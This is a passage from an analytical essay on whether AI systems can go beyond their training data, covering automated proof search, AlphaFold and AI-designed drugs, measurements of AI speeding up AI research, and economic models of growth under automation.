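4. Developers train the model on them, and it begins the next round with a wider range of examples.

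The first two steps are already powerful without the fourth. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes steps of a proof in Lean. Lean's compiler checks each step, and the model receives any error messages for its next attempt. The system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also included a second proving system and a pool of competing proof sketches. Its designers later found that the simplest version, with only a language model and the compiler's feedback, could solve the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest.

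An earlier DeepMind system, AlphaProof, included the training step. According to Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze*, one component created simpler, more general or similar variations of existing theorems and problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or refute each variation and learned from the results. Each variation it settled widened the coverage of its training data.

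A toy calculation shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose that the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 10^(−*d*), where *d* is its distance from the nearest training example. At distance 3, a model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average. If it is then trained on that solution, another 1,000 attempts can reach distance 6 from the original data. Ten such rounds would reach distance 30 after 10,000 attempts. Without retraining, solving a problem at that distance would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

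In each round, the model stays fairly close to examples it has already seen, but by the tenth round it is solving problems far outside its original range. It is interpolating relative to its latest training data and extrapolating relative to the text that people wrote. Whether a system "only interpolates" therefore depends on which training data it is compared with, as well as on how distance is measured.

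The calculation depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that a chain of intermediate problems leads to each discovery, each within reach of the one before, but some discoveries may have no such chain. The second is that solving one problem makes nearby problems easier. If learning a proof helps only with that proof, the range of problems the system can solve hardly grows.

The loop fails much faster with an unreliable checker. At distance 3, only one candidate in 1,000 is right. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates would pass about ten bad candidates for every good one, so roughly 91% of the new training data would be false. The next round would start from those errors. Branwen's daydreaming loop is vulnerable to this because its critic is another language model. *LLM Daydreaming* itself raises the possibility that outside judges would have to review ideas before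 the system stored them.

AI-driven discovery can also fail because experiments are too expensive or slow. If each test costs $10,000 in materials and labour, a round of 1,000 tests costs $10 million. If each test also takes six months, ten rounds take five years, even if the laboratory runs all the tests in a round at the same time. A better model can reduce the number of bad candidates, but it cannot shorten a test that has to wait for mice to age.

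A proof checker such as Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. As Hindustan Times points out, it can't confirm that this statement matches the famous problem it is meant to express, so people had to check that for the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is important, so a training loop that generates its own problems could fill its training data with correct but trivial results.

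### A dilemma for the critics

If mathematicians eventually find that the Riemann proof contains new concepts that came from Claude, then at least one AI system does more than interpolate, even in the wide sense, and the critics' first step is false. If they find only known tools in a new arrangement, then interpolation in the wide sense helped to settle a question that had been open for 167 years, and it is a much weaker limit than the critics supposed. Ord took the lack of such results in 2024 as a hint that models could not generalise into new dimensions, and that hint is now gone in either case.

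A critic might credit these discoveries to the people involved. That objection has some merit for the Riemann hypothesis, since Alpöge chose Stepanov's proof as the model and found the substitute for derivatives. It has much less merit for VP ≠ VNP, or for the 372 problems that OpenAI's model solved in one attempt each. Those results depended on human mathematics, but so does the work of every human mathematician.

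Critics could also reply that the model only interpolates and that the discoveries depend on the checker. A system might be little better than chance far from its training data and still find something there, because it can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. The model alone would then count as purely interpolating, since it would not be accurate beyond its training range, but the model and checker together would not. This seems a fair description of some successes, but it does little to help the critics. Companies and governments will use the combination, and its results are just as useful even if most attempts fail.

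The results do not show that machines can choose the questions. People had posed all four of the main problems, some of them generations ago, and Wolf's complaint was about questions rather than answers. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians similarly distinguish proving statements from "theory building", which means creating the concepts that explain why statements are true. Negative numbers, Masley's example, are such a concept. It is unclear whether AI can build theories, and a correct proof that nobody yet understands is poor evidence either way.

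### Beyond mathematics

The critics' best reply is that mathematics is unusual because a proof is either right or wrong, a computer can easily check it, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Understanding AI suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. In Patel's own medical example, a model that links two causes of a symptom produces only a hypothesis, and doctors still have to find out whether the treatment works.

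Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar point in May 2026, soon after his company's results on the Erdős problems. He said that AI was "nowhere near" general intelligence, which would require originality and creativity across many areas, not just one (Ratnam, 2026, *Google DeepMind AI solved 56-year-old math problems*).

The critics' reply has merit, but it changes their claim. They first said that networks cannot go beyond their training data, and now say that networks can do so only where results are easy to check. The new claim is more about laboratories and feedback than about networks. The reply also overlooks how much valuable work is easy to check. Engineers can test software, circuit designs and algorithms by computer, and some AI research can be tested the same way.

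Being easy to check doesn't guarantee that a discovery is useful either. In August 2026 the best known method of multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers took about *n*^2.37117 steps. By the end of November OpenAI's systems had lowered the exponent to 2.25 and proved that, in a standard model of arithmetic, no method can do better. In theory, doubling *n* now multiplies the work by 4.8 instead of 5.2. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications, but methods of this kind are often faster only for grids far larger than anyone uses. Root.cz notes that any benefit will depend on how efficiently the methods run on real hardware.

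Hassabis has proposed a test outside mathematics, in which a system would be trained only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Such a test would directly address Felin and Holweg's objection, because nearly all the data of 1911 agreed with Newton.

It would be hard to test fairly whether a model trained only on text from before 1911 could come up with general relativity. Much less text survives from that period than today's models train on, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data rather than a lack of originality. A success would be invalid if even one later textbook had slipped into the training data. A researcher could also give away most of the answer by asking for a theory in which matter curves space.

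A success would still not settle whether the system had gone beyond recombination, because a critic could describe general relativity as an extraordinarily difficult combination of existing parts. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and other mathematicians published the calculus for working with it by 1901. Einstein already had special relativity and the principle that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration when a friend, Marcel Grossmann, pointed him to the mathematics in 1912.

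Physicists in 1911 even had a quick way to check a new theory of gravity. Astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity says that the extra shift in each orbit is 6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, and *a* and *e* the size and eccentricity of the orbit. Putting in Mercury's values gives 43 arcseconds a century. A machine could test thousands of candidate theories against that number in a few hours, whereas ruling out one mistake in a new theory of ageing might take a decade of experiments.

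## Automating routine research

Few research projects require a new theory like general relativity. Most apply accepted ideas to a familiar kind of question, and researchers spend much of their time on steps they have done many times before. If AI took over those steps, science could speed up considerably even if no AI formed a new concept. Applying premises 1 and 3 to research, the speedup would depend on how much of the work is already known and whether the rest slows research down.

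### The tasks in a research project

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can perform. (A different economist, Charles Jones, developed the recipe model.) In his example of a cancer drug, a team identifies a mutation that drives the disease, works out the shape and behaviour of the protein involved, looks for a compound that interferes with it, and tests that compound in cells, animals and people. The team also reads earlier papers, writes code, and analyses and writes up results.

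Reading, coding, standard analysis and writing up rarely need a new concept, and published work contains many examples of each. Choosing which compounds to try involves recombining known parts and predicting which combinations will work. Running the experiments may not need a new idea either, but it takes physical work, equipment and time, so it can be hard to automate for reasons unrelated to novelty. Researchers need new concepts mainly when they choose the question or when the results make no sense.

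Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, divide research into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing. They expect AI's "interpolative power" to help most where data is plentiful, which so far has mainly been the design stage. Where data is sparse, they expect scientists' judgement to remain necessary.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn called routine research "normal science". Researchers doing normal science share a paradigm, a set of accepted theories, methods and model solutions, and solve puzzles within it, such as measuring a constant more precisely or extending a theory to a new material. In a revolution, they replace the paradigm, as physicists did when they gave up Newton's absolute time. A system that interpolates in the wide sense seems well suited to normal science, because the paradigm already supplies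 the concepts.

However, the match is only approximate. Normal puzzles can require great ingenuity, and some important discoveries, such as the double helix of DNA, solved a puzzle without overthrowing any paradigm. Surprises also turn up during normal work. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while experimenting with familiar equipment, when he noticed a glowing screen that should have stayed dark. Kuhn's distinction therefore doesn't show what percentage of research AI could take over.

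### From protein shapes to an approved drug

Protein structure prediction shows how interpolation can replace slow measurement. To measure a protein's shape, biologists typically grow crystals of it and fire X-rays through them, which can take months or years. One way to predict the shape instead is interpolation in the narrow sense. As *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) recounts, biologists noticed early on that proteins with similar chemical sequences fold into similar shapes, so they began to model proteins of unknown shape on relatives whose shapes they knew.

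AlphaFold compares versions of the same protein from many species to find positions in the sequence that tend to change together. Such positions probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network learned from more than 100,000 measured structures to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from these patterns. Biologists now have predicted structures for over 200 million proteins, although AlphaFold found no new principle of chemistry.

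AlphaFold's predictions are much less accurate for flexible proteins, proteins embedded in cell membranes and large complexes, according to *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025). The paper describes AlphaFold as assisting structural biologists at certain stages without replacing them. Biologists also use its predictions to speed up their own measurements.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ESM3, a related model, did more than interpolate when it generated a glowing protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. The protein is good evidence against the narrow claim but weaker evidence against the wide one, because the researchers had prompted ESM3 with the parts of a natural protein that make it glow.

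Developing a drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape. Scientists at Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped them choose a protein called TNIK as the target and design a molecule that blocks it. Cancer researchers already knew about TNIK, but targeting it to treat scarring was new. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, the scientists reported that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the molecule. They finished that stage in early 2021.

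Since then, the drug's progress has depended mostly on trials. In one with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the result was encouraging but far from conclusive. Insilico Medicine's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, reports that a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, dosed its first patient on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. The stages after design would then have lasted about nine years, so designing the drug instantly would have brought it to patients only 18 months sooner.

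AI could still increase the number of new drugs without making any of them available much sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. It would take results from many drugs, not one promising candidate, to show whether the success rate is rising.

### Which topics scientists choose

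In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI. They applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

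Some of this gap may exist because productive scientists are quicker to adopt new tools. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress, because a scientist can split one result into three papers without discovering anything more.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with software that represents each paper as a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely batches of papers spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less than batches of other papers, so scientists using AI work on more similar subjects, apparently because they favour those with abundant data. Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies,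 but AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Most of the methods in the study predate today's language models, and the results for the latest period are preliminary.

Papers on the same few subjects may still be original, because each can combine ideas in an unusual way. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on several measures of novelty, including new combinations of existing knowledge, though the effect depends on how scientists use AI.

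AI can also draw scientists towards neglected subjects. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Stein (2026), which found that after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research building on protein structures increased for proteins that had lacked structural information, relative to those that already had it. The contrast with Hao and colleagues makes sense if scientists go where there is data. A tool that needs abundant data attracts them to subjects that already have it, whereas AlphaFold supplied data for subjects that lacked it. Even a purely interpolating system could therefore broaden science by filling gaps that had discouraged research.

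### When AI research feeds on itself

AI research differs from drug research in that many of its experiments run entirely on computers and its results can improve the systems that do the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain when this feedback loop accelerates progress. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort on it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort improves the automated researchers enough that the next doubling takes less time, and if *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

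Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, which economists call a singularity. Real growth would hit a physical limit first, but it could become very fast before then. Human population once followed a similar pattern. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's note, it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion.

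Estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of the threshold. Data on efficiency gains give about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard class of optimisation problems and 1.4 for image recognition. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at roughly 50%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to a network of research sectors. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more automated researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth is "explosive" in this paper's sense if it keeps accelerating. This happens if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop does so alone. In the simpler version of the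 rule, the values of *r* add up, so software at 0.8 and chip design at 0.3 would together pass the threshold.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Critics could easily grant the 5%, but they would dispute that AI can fully automate software research. A purely interpolating system that could do 90% of software research but never learn to do the rest would not meet the simulation's condition. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. This addresses the objection that the remaining tasks are difficult, but not the stronger objection that AI can never do them.

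Running more copies of the system might not help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes standard models for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. A limit on novelty would cap capability while efficiency kept improving.

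### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

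*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The lowest figure would mean almost no acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two caveats from METR: the index consists of easily checked tasks, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff using the newest internal model reported working up to 12 times as fast, but METR regarded those informal polls as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot examine most of the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

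The share that AI deserves credit for is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing that researchers use for experiments. In the model that Tadepalli adopts, software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

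Doubling labour alone raises progress by only 46%, because the extra researchers share the same computers. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has good reason to buy more computing power too. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

Unlike METR's study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) can show whether the research involved new concepts. It tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model described each experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it on a single chip, and the model used the results to plan the next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of the chip's time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

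That standard needed 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same quality (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results showed no such acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. It labeled each one as a known recipe with new settings, a combination of published components, a combination with at least one component substantially modified, or a submission with a newly invented component. Combinations of published components were the largest group among the more efficient attempts. None of the 540 contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human submissions, of which 20% were known recipes,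 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications.

On these problems, experts with backgrounds at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did their best work without a new component, and a model surpassed them in the same way. This directly supports premise 1, at least for short projects. But a limit of 40 hours on one chip favours familiar methods, because a new idea often performs badly until someone has spent months refining it. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of the two models they tested fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The researchers had also already chosen which problems were worth solving.

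### Tasks that hold back the rest

Benjamin Jones asks how much faster research would go if AI did a share γ of the tasks and people did the others. In the strictest version of his model, no task can make up for another, so progress depends on the slowest. If AI performs its share *C* times as cheaply as people, a fixed budget buys progress

1/((1 − γ) + γ/*C*)

times as fast as before.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI 10 times as cheap | AI 100 times as cheap | AI free |
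|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When AI does 50% of the tasks, making it ten times cheaper adds almost nothing to progress, while at 99% it multiplies progress more than fivefold. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limits are higher. In one such case, free AI that does half the tasks quadruples progress instead of doubling it, but progress is still limited as long as people have to do some of the tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume, more optimistically, that the productivities of their four stages multiply together, so making design a hundred times as productive makes science as a whole a hundred times as productive. The development of rentosertib fits Jones's model better, since faster design did little to shorten the trials.

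If developing new concepts makes up a tenth of research, then under the strict version of the claim that AI only interpolates, AI could speed up research at most tenfold. That would still be an enormous change. But a tenfold speedup assumes that the whole budget can move to developing new concepts, and a laboratory cannot retrain all its technicians as theorists.

Some limits would remain even if AI could do every task. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers does not double progress if they all do the same work. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. In AI research, too, some experiments have to finish before anyone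 can plan the next ones. Copies of a single model also tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The effect of automating research on growth depends on how quickly researchers improve their ability to divide and coordinate work. If that ability keeps pace with the number of automated researchers, the usual conclusions about explosive growth hold. If it grows more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it grows slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and observing when additional agents stop helping.

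Choosing better experiments could relax this constraint. TasteVal ran experiments one at a time, so a multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the expert's result in less than half the time on the same chip. A system that needs fewer rounds spends less time waiting for experiments to finish. But *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the length of a development cycle eventually limits how fast improvements can compound. If a new model takes three months to train, its improvements cannot help build the next model until training ends.

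### If nobody found new concepts

If AI made routine research abundant but neither people nor machines ever found another new concept, progress would continue for a while, because existing concepts leave many unsolved puzzles and untried combinations. But ideas would probably keep getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their figures for the American economy as a whole imply an *r* of about a third, far below the estimates for AI software. At that value, ten times as much research would eventually make technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise be (10^(1/3) is about 2.2), but would not permanently raise the growth rate.

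If companies added enough chips to expand research effort by 30% a year, technology would improve by about 10% a year at the same *r*. Routine research could sustain this rapid progress for as long as companies could keep adding chips and the electricity to run them.

Every historical estimate of *r* comes from a period when people were also finding new concepts, which weakens this calculation. Chip designers drew on quantum physics, new lasers and new materials, and the combinations in TasteVal used components that someone had invented, many of them recently. Without new components, *r* might fall well below a third, and no one knows how quickly. But people might supply new components faster if machines took over the routine work.

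Automated research might also help scientists know where to look. Kuhn thought that revolutions begin with anomalies, results that the paradigm cannot explain, and that scientists find them during normal work. A laboratory that ran a thousand times as many routine experiments should find more anomalies, if it could distinguish them from chance results and errors. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A system with that habit might pursue results that were only noise, or dismiss a real anomaly, such as the glowing screen that led Röntgen to discover X-rays, as faulty equipment.

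## Automating routine labour without new inventions

Even if research stopped, an economy could grow quickly by building more of the machines people already know how to build. Rich countries can't do this now because machines need people to run them. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its first few ovens and almost nothing from its hundredth, because nobody is free to use it. The number of workers grows slowly, so economists usually attribute long-run growth to new technology that makes each worker more productive. Robots that could do the bakers' work, and also make ovens and more robots, would remove the limit set by the number of workers.

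### Machines that make machines

The simplest model of such an economy is *Y* = *AK*, where *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the value of all machines and buildings, and *A* is how much a dollar's worth of them produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by *sAK* − δ*K* a year, a rate of *sA* − δ.

Suppose $100,000 worth of robots and equipment produces $50,000 worth of goods a year, so *A* is 0.5. People spend 30% of this output, or $15,000, on new machines, while $5,000 worth of old ones wear out. The stock grows by $10,000, or 10%, that year and by another 10% the next. Output doubles about every seven years with no new inventions after the first robots.

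The result depends heavily on *A*, so full automation brings fast growth only if robots are cheap relative to the work they do. Growth would be 25% a year if *A* were 1, but only 2.5% if it were 0.25. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its model of the American economy with capital worth 2.5 years of output, and capital earned about 42% of income in 2023. A dollar's worth of today's capital therefore earns about 17 cents a year. Robots that did no better would only just replace themselves, since 30% of 17 cents is about the 5 cents that wear out.

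*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models of this kind and concludes that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and push labour's share of income towards zero, but that automating research alone might not. If *r*, the return to research effort, is about a third, as it seems to be for the economy as a whole, then machines that did all the research but no other work would raise long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grew at 1% a year, long-run growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%, though it could be much faster for a while as more computing power went into research. In these models, machines that can dig, weld and drive but can't invent anything therefore matter more in the long run than machines that can only do research.

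Natural resources eventually slow this kind of growth. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%, and note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Suppose the share is 5%, so that output is proportional to *K*^0.95. With the same starting values as before, capital would take about 90 years to grow a thousandfold, and by then its growth would have slowed from 10% to 5.6% a year. Growth would eventually stop without new ideas, but it wouldn't take many to sustain it. Long-run growth in this version equals the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share, so technology that improved by only 0.5% a year would sustain growth of 10%.

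### The physical work this assumes

Machines could multiply without people only if robots mined the ore, ran the chip plants, drove the trucks, put up the buildings and repaired one another. A chatbot that did every office job would not start this process. Trammell and Korinek observe that robotics has advanced more slowly than AI for cognitive work, and they do not estimate how likely full automation is.

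They do describe a weaker requirement, in which robots do all the work of making machines but people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. Suppose capital can partly replace labour in services, so that a 1% increase in capital raises consumption by 0.4%. If capital then grows at 10% a year, consumption might grow at 4%. If services depend more strictly on people, consumption growth hardly speeds up, however many machines there are.

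Work in mines, factories and warehouses suits a system that only interpolates, because it is repetitive and the owners can rearrange the sites for robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably still do for decades, including running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring has much to do with making machines. Still, even a well-ordered factory breaks down in ways nobody has recorded, and someone has to fix it.

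### How much the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Tasks that only people can do hold back the whole economy, just as they hold back research. Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the standard example, the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

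The strength of a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far people shift towards something when it becomes cheaper. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price of software falls by 10%, people use only about 5% more software relative to everything else, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If σ is above 1, their use rises enough to increase that share.

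Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1. The mathematics is simplest at 0.5, where output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of the different tasks in this way:

1/*Y* = *a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + …

Each *a* reflects how important a task is, and each term's share of the total equals that task's share of income. Suppose machines make tasks with a combined income share of *s* free and unlimited. (This *s* is not the savings rate of the earlier model.) Those tasks' terms fall to zero and the remaining terms sum to (1 − *s*)/*Y*, so output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. For other elasticities, the multiple is (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

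| Share of income that becomes free | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is more realistic. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but they argue that σ must be lower because those estimates also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. The history of computers is consistent with a low σ. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

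The formula assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workers and equipment that automation displaced could do the remaining tasks equally well, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be the square of the figure in the table, or fourfold for a 50% share and a hundredfold for 90%. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain probably starts near the table's figures and rises over the years as people change jobs.

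Every gain in the table happens only once. If a tenfold rise took thirty years, on top of ordinary growth of 2%, the economy would grow at about 10% a year over that period, which would be transformative by almost any standard. With a 50% share and an elasticity of 0.3, the extra growth over the same period would be only about 1% a year, which few people would call transformative.

### Two simulated futures

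Jones and Tonetti also simulated how automation might unfold over time, after first estimating how much it had contributed in the past. They estimated that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Most of the benefit came from extending machines to more tasks, because weak links soon limit the gains from better machines for a fixed set of tasks. For AI, this suggests that covering many tasks matters more than excelling at a few.

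In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the faster simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If 3% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

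Both simulations include a steady flow of new ideas, so neither forecasts a world without invention. Both also rely on an uncertain measurement, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

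*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticised an earlier draft in which a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. In the draft's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. Coey also suggested adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment in AI, because slow-growing human labour is the main drag on growth in the model. Coey did not build the revised model, so the size of these effects is unknown.

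The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer version of the fast simulation. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and that robots should match a typical person at general work by about 2030. Teaching a robot a new task, on this view, mostly takes enough spending on training and does not require new insights. If that is right, a purely interpolating system could remove nearly all the weak links. But there will be no growth explosion if a few per cent of tasks cannot be automated, however good the robots are at the others.

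Trammell and Korinek argue that the invention of new jobs need not prevent full automation. They reason that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that reproduced all of them could also do any new job that people can do. But one of those abilities is coping with unfamiliar situations, and critics say AI lacks it.

### Rare cases inside ordinary jobs

Nobody knows what share of paid work today's training data covers. Economists often estimate this by counting how many of a job's tasks AI could perform. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this research, explains that such counts mislead because jobs consist of steps in sequence, and AI saves the most labour when it can do an unbroken run of them. A job in which AI can do only every second step may need nearly as many people as before, because someone has to take over the work, check it and hand it back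 each time.

Unfamiliar cases also limit the gain from automation. Suppose 5% of an insurance office's claims are unfamiliar, and each takes staff five times as long as an ordinary claim. Those claims then fill 21% of the staff's time. If software handled all the ordinary claims and passed the rest to the staff, each employee could cover slightly under five times as many claims. The gain would be twentyfold only if unfamiliar claims took no longer than ordinary ones.

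That assumes the software can tell which claims are strange. If it can't, an employee has to look at every claim, and the time this takes limits the gain. Recognising a strange claim doesn't require a new concept, though, even if resolving it does.

Mistakes do more damage in work that consists of many dependent steps. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only 67% of 20-step projects without a mistake. This is why inconsistent answers to easy questions, like those found with Google's exam, are harmful. If a checker after each step catches nine in ten mistakes and the AI corrects them, the 67% rises to 96%, but many jobs have no such checker.

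Markets may help fill the gaps in the data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gather data from their work. When tasks depend on one another, those with the least data hold back the rest, so they attract investment and automation keeps spreading. This gives companies a reason to collect data on even difficult tasks, though still not on those unique to a single firm.

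Gathering the data also takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and how the public may not want to take part in the experiment.

### Learning on the job

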